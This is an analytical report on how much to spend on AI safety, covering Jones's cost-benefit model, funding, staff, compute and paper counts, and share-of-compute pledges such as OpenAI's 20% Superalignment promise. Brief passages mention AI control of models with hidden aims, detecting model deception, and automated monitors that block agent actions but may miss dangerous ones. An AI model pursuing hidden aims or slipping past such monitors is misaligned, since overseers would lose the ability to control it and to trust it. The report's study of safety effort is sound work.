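| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
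| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best budget is smaller when spending works badly or very well than when it works moderately well. If a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, each dollar reduces risk so little that it makes sense to spend less. If it would remove 80%, a smaller budget achieves most of the reduction. Better safety methods could therefore raise or lower the amount that counts as enough.

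### Why the answer is often zero

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%.

The zeros follow from the shape of the risk function. Because returns diminish from the start, the first dollar is always the best one, and if it doesn't pay for itself then no later dollar will. Jones gives an approximate test, in which spending should be zero whenever

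$$\xi\,T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

WTP is the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. Its baseline value is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If any one of the baseline risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. People who put the risk at 0.1% but accept the rest of the model would therefore also get a best budget of zero.

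Only 1.8% of the model's runs gave a budget above zero but below 1% of GDP, because the budget rises steeply once the first dollar spent brings more benefit than it costs.

The 8.1% figure averages the best budget for each scenario, assuming the government knows which one it is in. In practice it doesn't know, so it has to set one budget for all of them. To do that it would average the benefit of each extra dollar across the scenarios, which can lead to a different figure.

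### The baseline answer in dollars

The baseline result looks odd in dollars because the spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 to each person. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The gap comes from how the March 2025 working paper counts time. The model sets income over the ten-year period equal to 1, so one year's GDP is a tenth. But it values a life at about 120 times income, a multiple that is correct only for one year's income. In effect, the model puts ten years of payments into safety but counts only one year of them as a loss to the decision-maker. If ten years' income is the unit throughout, a life is worth about 12 units instead of 120. The first dollar spent on safety then returns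 42 cents instead of $4.20, and the best safety budget in the baseline case is zero.

Jones used the same parameters in slides from August 2025, so this arithmetic applies to both the working paper and the slides. His chapter in the University of Chicago Press volume *The Economics of Transformative AI* may treat the ten-year period differently, so readers would need to check its units before applying the arithmetic there.

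With consistent units, the model implies that spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk reaches about 2.4%, if the other baseline values stay the same. Of the eleven variations on the baseline that Jones tabulates, only the one that gives weight to future generations would still justify any spending, at about 5% of GDP. Spending also isn't worthwhile when averaged over the full ranges in his simulations, since the first dollar then returns roughly 50 cents.

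People who think the danger is greater still have a case for large spending. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the model with consistent units is 8.3% of GDP a year. The size of the risk therefore matters more than the working paper suggests. Under the paper's mixed units, a 1% risk is ample reason to spend, and a sceptic has to argue that the risk is closer to 0.2%. Once the units are made consistent, an advocate of spending has to argue that the risk is above 2%, or that the model should count lives the baseline leaves out.

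### A ceiling from information security

Companies face a smaller version of the same question when they decide how much to spend on computer security. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, a company should never spend more on security than about 37% of its expected loss from a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses their model to discuss spending on controls over what AI agents may do.

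The limit is easy to derive for a risk that decays exponentially, as the removable part does in Jones's model. Let $D$ be the expected loss with no protection and let $k$ be the return on the first dollar. The company minimises the sum of spending and remaining expected loss, and the best budget $E^{*}$ as a share of the expected loss is

$$\frac{E^{*}}{D} = \frac{\ln k}{k}$$

This share is largest when $k$ equals $e$, about 2.72, where it reaches $1/e$, or 36.8%. If the first dollar returns 10 dollars, the best share is 23%, and if it returns 100 dollars, the share is under 5%, because extremely effective protection soon leaves little risk to reduce. If the first dollar returns less than a dollar, the best budget is zero.

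In the AI example, a 1% risk of death, with a life valued at $10 million, is an expected loss of $100,000 per person. Spending could remove half of that loss, so the limit on total spending is 37% of $50,000, or about $18,400 per person. Over ten years that is $1,840 a year, about 2.2% of GDP per person. Anyone who accepts these assumptions should spend no more than this, however effective the spending is.

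The result depends on the strong assumptions that the company bears the whole loss, cares only about its expected size, and makes a single decision. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of response function, both with returns that diminish from the first dollar. The limit can fail for an all-or-nothing measure. If a measure costs $90 and removes an expected loss of $100, and nothing cheaper has any effect, it is worth buying even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Some AI safety work may be like this, for instance if a half-finished method for controlling a very capable system gives no protection.

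The limit is also a share of the loss, so somebody has to value the loss before calculating the limit. A company can estimate what a stolen customer database would cost it, but the value of the loss from human extinction depends on whose lives count.

### Whose lives count

Jones's baseline counts only the decision-maker's own remaining life, to show that even a selfish person would pay for safety. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for governments, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risk. Supporters of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often use it to argue for preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which no democratic government could adopt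 as policy.

When Jones includes future people, he assumes only as many as are alive today and values each newborn life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises his optimal baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP and lowers the share of simulations with an optimal budget of zero from 33.1% to 15%. If he counted the trillions of people who might live over the coming millennia, their value would far outweigh every other factor in the model.

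That larger sum depends on humanity surviving all the other dangers ahead. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last about five more centuries, so surviving this one gains only about five centuries. If the chance is 1%, it can expect to last about a hundred. A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by claiming that the risk is unusually high now and will fall once humanity gets through the present danger, but the size of today's risk doesn't support that further claim.

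The result may depend just as much on whether the government paying for the programme counts people in other countries. In his slides, Jones describes his baseline as one in which spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For the United States, that means spending about $29 trillion. Among 340 million Americans, the cut would prevent 850,000 expected deaths at $34 million each, which fails a test of $10 million per death. If the spending protected all eight billion people in the world, it would prevent 20 million expected deaths at about $1.4 million each, and would pass.

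*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that safety needs over a thousand times its present funding. A commenter objected that charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. The $1.4 million figure is nearly 300 times as high. This is a serious objection for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but it has less force against a government's decision to protect its own citizens. The $10 million measures what people will give up for their own safety, and few would accept a higher risk of death so that the money could save more people elsewhere.

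### What governments pay to avoid extinction

In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on the paper, the economist Judith Chevalier tested the $10 million figure against asteroid risk, which governments already pay to reduce. Asteroids resemble AI in that a large one could kill everyone and a country that deflects it protects all the others for free.

She estimates that, without any defence, the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that NASA's programme, which in 2022 changed the course of a harmless asteroid in a test, has halved this risk. Over ten years, that removes a risk of 12 in a million at a cost of at most $3 billion. For a population of 340 million, the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as the comparable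 figure in Jones's model. Using $0.75 million in that model brings the best baseline budget to zero, even with the working paper's own units.

The public doesn't seem indifferent. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. If people misjudge small probabilities, governments spend too little on asteroids, and the $10 million figure can still be used to set the threshold. If people really value extinction differently, adding up individual lives gives the wrong price, and it is unclear what would replace it.

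A third possible explanation is free-riding. A government that expects others to contribute nothing may rationally spend much less than would be best if every country contributed. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back from risky development also gives up income. Jones's model leaves this problem out because a single decision-maker chooses for everyone.

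### How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Cost-benefit analysis can also supply the risk tolerance $T$ used in the risk thresholds, by estimating the largest chance of extinction that the benefits of advanced AI would justify. Jones (2024) uses a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, people would accept a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because very rich people would gain little from more wealth and could still lose their lives. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be trading one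 risk of death for another.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) similarly ask how much a benevolent planner for all humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They compare a future of abundance under well-behaved AI with several in which AI takes over and people die out, at once or later. A planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might choose not to build such an AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. That choice reverses only if satisfaction from consumption can grow without limit, so that enough wealth outweighs the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk. They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety.

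These results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from different assumptions about how people would value wealth far beyond anything in history. The risk tolerances are also far higher than those regulators use in other industries, although the promised benefit is far larger than that of a nuclear plant. Even a planner willing to spend heavily to avoid extinction would still have to find effective measures to fund.

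### The weakest number in the model

The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it. The working paper assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove 50% of the removable risk, and its simulations treat every value from 0 to 99% as equally likely. It derives neither assumption from data. Jones also makes a rougher calculation in the paper, in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, and he puts a question mark beside that figure. The corresponding reduction in the baseline solution is 0.275%, more than 27 times as large. The economist Danial Lashkari, who discussed the paper at a conference, put two question marks over the 0.01% figure in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

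The risk function also assumes that more safety spending always lowers the risk. A second commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, and pointed out that many people in the field already accuse each other of increasing the danger. If spending can do harm, the risk starts to rise beyond some level of spending, and it may be necessary to manage a larger budget better before adding more money.

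Lashkari also asks whether a single best guess is the right basis for a decision when nobody knows the probabilities. One alternative is to consider a range of plausible probabilities and choose the action whose worst case is least bad. Although this rule is cautious, the best budget under it can be zero, because the worst case may be one in which spending does not lower the risk.

Even without knowing how effective safety spending is, an analyst can calculate how effective a given budget would have to be to justify its cost. Jones says in his slides that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, would be straightforward to justify. That costs each American about $2,900 over ten years. At $10 million a life, the benefits cover the cost if the programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. The baseline risk function gives a reduction of only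 0.012 points, but that function is a guess, so a reader may reasonably prefer to judge directly whether the programme could achieve 0.03. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.03% can reject the budget, because even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost.

### Mitigation is more than research

These percentages all include more than spending on research. Jones uses "mitigation" for anything that lowers the risk but also reduces consumption. In his Covid comparison, the 4% of GDP was mostly output that people gave up by staying at home, and only a small part could have gone to laboratories. His later slides list slower development and a focus on narrow uses of AI, such as medical research, alongside safety research. Gilson reports his minimum of 1% of GDP as more than $310 billion a year. A country could reach that sum by delaying a profitable technology, without hiring any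 safety researchers.

This makes it harder to compare the result with present effort. If slowing down counts as mitigation, the total should include the income a company gives up by postponing a release, which a count of salaries and grants would miss. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk also change how fast AI develops, so it is hard to decide how much to spend separately from how fast to build. Jones's spending model takes the development of AI as given and treats future income as fixed. A slowdown would lower that income and delay the cures that count as benefits in his 2024 thought experiment. It would also give researchers more time, which might make each dollar of research worth more. A model that allowed for a slowdown would therefore have to solve for the pace of development as well as the amount of spending.

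## Counting the effort in money, people, compute and papers

Nobody keeps a single account of present safety effort, the $E_{\text{now}}$ in the formula for the gap. Grants, staff pages, computing logs and conference papers each record part of it, in units that can't be added together. These records also leave out the cost of going slower, which Jones counts as mitigation. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed public documents for a share offering in October 2026. The documents show that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

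### Money

The philanthropic money that outsiders can trace comes mainly from eleven funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 60 |
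| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

Giving will more than triple in a year if the forecasts are right, but some of them are little more than extrapolation. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the $350 million forecast for the year assumes that the second half will match it. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million by the middle of the year, but its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

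Some money appears twice, because large funders give to small ones that pass it on. But the four smallest regranting funds account for only about $33 million of the 2026 total, so leaving them out would lower it by less than 2%. Undercounting is probably a bigger error, because Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the grants it has published, and private donors who announce nothing are missing.

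Governments add much less. The Indian newspaper Mint puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, at about £66 million, and that of the equivalent US agency at $10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the two budgets total about $96 million a year, roughly a sixth of what the philanthropists gave in 2025. The British institute received £240 million in 2025, 3.6 times its annual budget. That sum probably covers several years, so adding it to the annual budget would count some money twice. These figures come from the press and leave out the European AI Office and every Chinese body.

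The largest amount missing from these counts is the companies' own spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed. The draft described the returns on that spending as unclear and said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion. If even 5% of that went to safety, Anthropic alone spent more on it than all eleven funders gave. A total of grants and government budgets is therefore a lower bound, perhaps far below the actual amount.

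### People

The fullest public count of people in the field, from September 2025, was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The researcher who made it had counted about 400 in 2022. For the new count, he listed organisations with the help of an AI search tool, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many of its people worked on safety.

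Readers soon found errors in both directions. The list included one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Others thought the total was too low, because many academics study AI safety outside organisations that use the term and the list covered few Chinese institutes. One reader noticed that the new count had raised the figures for past years as well as the present, and inferred that the true technical total might still be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600.

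Part of that upward revision arises because the new count assigns each organisation its present staff from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the figures for the early years, so the field has probably grown faster than the 21% a year that the count implies for technical staff.

Company headcounts are a weak point of any such list. This one includes 105 people at the companies, with 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, plus 20 governance staff across the first two. A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in March 2026 gives a much higher number, 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people those four companies employ. The companies had declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai,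 a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate, which it made by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

Most of the difference between 105 and 373 probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people who keep AI systems secure or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Glass.ai also counted temporary fellows, outsiders who report software flaws for a reward, and some staff with titles as general as "member of technical staff". If its 373 replaced the 105 in the earlier count, the world total would rise from 1,100 to about 1,370.

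OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true one. This could well be right. If 500 engineers at a company each spent a fifth of their time on safety, their work would equal that of 100 full-time staff, but a search of job titles would count none of it. However, any company could make the same claim, and outsiders can't check it without timesheets or an audit.

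Even an exact headcount would be a poor guide to results. The column compares the size of the safety teams to the number of passengers on a single transatlantic flight, and presents the low number as alarming. It also mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize. A few hundred people may be far too few to make advanced AI safe, but we can't conclude that from their number without knowing how hard the problem is.

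### Compute

Compute is the largest cost of building advanced AI, so safety's share of it might show a company's priorities better than job titles do. The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures for the public, including how the company divides its compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. If the AI-run research is part of the same total, it used at most half of the compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed 6% of the whole.

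Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so the 6% is a cautious figure. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) also reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. A researcher can run many tests on a finished model with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. A company could therefore assign a large part of its best staff to safety and still report that safety uses a low share of its compute.

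Safety's share of compute also depends on which week is measured. Suppose safety teams use 6 of 100 units in a week with no large training run. If a run then adds 50 units, safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, even though the safety teams use as much compute as before. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these measures. Measurements over a longer period would show how much the share varies.

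The 6% also allows a rough estimate in dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Indian Express, some of it on research and the rest on serving customers. If half went to research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $270 million of compute in those six months. Over a year, that would be close to the total the eleven funders gave in 2025, without counting salaries.

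Outsiders can estimate the denominator of this share for other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the compute that five large developers use to develop models and to run them, but this method cannot separate safety work from the rest. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours, type of work, user and model. Each company would then publish how much compute went to capability research and how much to everything else.

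They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose of verifying large cuts in capability research, such as a fall from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. It may not be accurate enough for measuring safety effort. If the error means six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the safety share Anthropic reported, which was 6% of research compute alone. A law requiring a minimum safety share would need a more accurate measure.

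### Papers

Published research is easy to count. In one count, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and sorted the papers into four classes. It classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The other classes were general capabilities, ethics and fairness, and a mixed class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

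The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Only nine of the papers deal with AI control, the study of how to stop a model doing harm even if it has hidden aims. Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in control, has about ten staff, so relying on conference papers would greatly underestimate how many people work on it.

The staff count, however, seems to miss many people. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Even allowing for the links that the search missed, probably about a tenth, most of these papers came from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would leave out.

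Other searches define safety more widely and draw on different collections of papers. *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, including work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The conference count has just 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022. ETO's articles still made up only 2% of AI research, because ETO compared them with AI papers of every kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 published between January 2020 and March 2025, or 12.5%. The two percentages are shares of different sets of papers, so they don't show that safety's share of research rose from 2% to 12.5%.

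What companies publish is an even weaker guide to what they do. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety appeared to fall over time at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI, but Finke doubted that this measured the companies' priorities. One reader pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate blog on alignment (getting an AI system's aims to match what people intend). Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models.

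The second reader also noted that the companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, a problem that better searching wouldn't solve. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

All these counts require separating safety research from capability research, which is work meant to make AI systems more powerful, but much of the field's work counts as both.

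Companies train models on human judgements of the models' answers, so that the models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training makes a model less likely to help someone build a weapon. It also turns a program that only continues text into a product people will pay for, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would do it anyway.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. A researcher who finds the internal pattern that accompanies deception could use it to build an alarm. The same methods could also help an engineer understand and correct a model's arithmetic mistakes. When a project starts, it may be unclear which use will matter more.

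Intentions are easy to claim, so sorting the work by what the researchers intended is unreliable. Asking whether the company would have done the work for profit alone gives a better idea of what concern about catastrophe has added. But that test excludes profitable work that reduces the risk, and outsiders can seldom apply it.

The conference papers show how much the choice matters. Their safety class covers 17 topics, and the table removes some that have an obvious commercial use.

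| Papers counted as safety | Number | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without training for alignment | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Also without interpretability | 1,214 | 2.2% |
| Also without robustness to attack, red-teaming and safeguards | 431 | 0.8% |

The widest total is more than five times the narrowest. The last definition leaves 431 papers, on subjects such as supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, testing for dangerous abilities, and detecting deception. This definition is probably too narrow. It excludes safeguards that might prevent a terrorist from getting help with a virus, only because paying customers want them too.

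The same choice affects compute. Suppose that 6% of a company's research compute served safety alone and another 10% served safety and capability equally. The company would report 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it split the shared work evenly, and 16% if it counted all of it as safety. Publishing the shared part separately would let readers apply their own definition.

Definitions can also be much broader. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "responsible AI" along 14 dimensions, including safety, privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability. All of these may deserve money, but a company that counted its whole responsible-AI budget as effort against catastrophe would overstate that effort. The report also cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, so a total across all dimensions could include some work that undoes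 the results of other work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that would limit capability research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly. Companies would have a reason to relabel capability research to avoid the limit, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit. They also don't much mind how an activity is classified if it uses very little compute.

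Counting doubtful work as "capability" and ignoring activities that use little compute both suit a limit on capability research, but they would distort a count of safety effort. The first would make the safety total too low, and the second would leave out theorists, policy analysts and anyone else who works mainly on a laptop. A company that wants to look careful and one trying to get around a limit on capability research both gain from calling as much work as possible "safety". An auditor who didn't trust the labels might reasonably start from the narrow total and make the company argue for each addition.

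### When AI agents do the research

A headcount leaves out work done by AI, which is becoming more common in AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic made this assessment itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

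About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little help, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, which takes the figure from the prospectus.

A headcount can miss research done by AI agents. In an experiment from April 2026, Anthropic gave nine agents an AI safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, in 800 combined hours and for about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. A staff count would include only the two people, and a funding count would record the agents' work as a small grant,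 at about $22.50 an hour.

This was one demonstration, run by the company that sells the agents. The problem also had a numerical score, so the agents could keep trying things and checking whether the score improved. Many questions in AI safety have no such score, including whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well when it matters.

To include agents in a headcount, someone would have to decide how many researchers each one is worth, much as PJM discounts a solar panel's rated output. If safety had the same 12% share of Anthropic's agents in August as it had of AI-run research compute in July, about 3,600 agents were working on safety, or roughly 30 for each of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found. If each agent is worth a hundredth of a researcher, because people have to check everything it does, the agents add the equivalent of 36 people. If each is worth a tenth, they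 add 360. Counting agents could therefore make the safety staff about 30% larger than the headcount or four times as large, and there is no agreed way to choose between these values.

A count of researchers also leaves out the routine protective work that AI does. An automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action before the agents carry it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see only about 50 of the most serious cases each week. Doing this checking by hand would have required an enormous staff, but the number of decisions checked does not show how many dangerous ones the monitors missed.

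Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending. As agents replace people, spending shifts from wages to compute, so a rising capital share would mean that headcounts miss more of the work. They also want data on whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. If safety is 6% of a company's research output, and agents double that output but triple the rest, safety's share falls to about 4%, even if no one has left the safety team.

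## Thresholds set as a share of budget or compute

Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research compute, and several proposals also define "enough" as a share. Checking such a rule doesn't require an estimate of risk. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 50% are unlikely to agree on whether a company keeps its risk below 1% a month, but they can use the same compute log to agree on whether a quarter of its chip-hours went to safety. A share also adjusts to a company's size. Requiring every company to employ 100 safety researchers could ruin a start-up and would cost Google very little, while requiring a fifth of the budget would burden both. If a company doubles its compute, a fixed share doubles the compute for safety research without any change to the rule.

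### Three proposals and their denominators

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They argue that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also think more research may make progress because so few people have worked on the problems, though they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. These reasons support a large increase, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

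The paper describes a one-third share for safety as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. If a research budget has only two parts, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities, and equal funding would require half. The paper also counts a broad range of work toward the third, including interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations.

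The AAAS, which publishes *Science*, changed the proposal's denominator in its media release, carried by Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. It left out "AI R&D" and wrote "at least one-third of their budgets". For a company that spends $100 billion a year, including $10 billion on AI research, this raises the proposed minimum from $3.3 billion to $33 billion.

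OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It promised compute because the team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and run it on a vast scale. The company did not explain why it chose 20%.

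The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require AI companies to use "a minimum fraction (e.g., 25%) of their compute for transparent safety research", meaning published research. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that the group could accept companies spending all of it on capabilities. It would rise to about 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress. A second rule would reserve 70% of compute for outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research when the safety minimum is 25%.

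These percentages can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 to serve customers, 350 for capability research and 50 for safety research. If its research budget is all compute, giving safety a third of that budget would take 133 units. Giving safety a quarter of all compute would take 250 units, so the lower percentage is the stricter rule. Under the full AI Futures plan, safety would get 25 of every 30 units used for research, or 83%. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, its 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total, which is below the 5% starting floor.

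The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25% figure on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. But nuclear regulators set safety requirements, and the 20–30% is what builders spend to meet them. An AI company could devote the same share of its compute to safety and still be far less safe than a nuclear plant.

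### What happened to the 20% pledge

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but these people said its leaders routinely turned the team down. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation puts the team's share of compute at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

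The evidence that the team got much less than a fifth is therefore fairly strong. Whether OpenAI was breaking its promise at any given moment is harder to say, because one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. If OpenAI's compute in July 2023 is 100 units, they work out roughly as follows:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
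|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Little at first, most in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives four times as much compute as the other two. Under the last reading, a team with 2% in its first year was exactly on schedule, and nobody could have shown a breach before the fourth year, which the team did not last long enough to reach.

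The wording also left open which work would count toward the promise. In one sentence OpenAI promised the compute "to this effort", and in another to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore have counted work done outside the new team. It did rule out some of that work, since it described the new team as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer.

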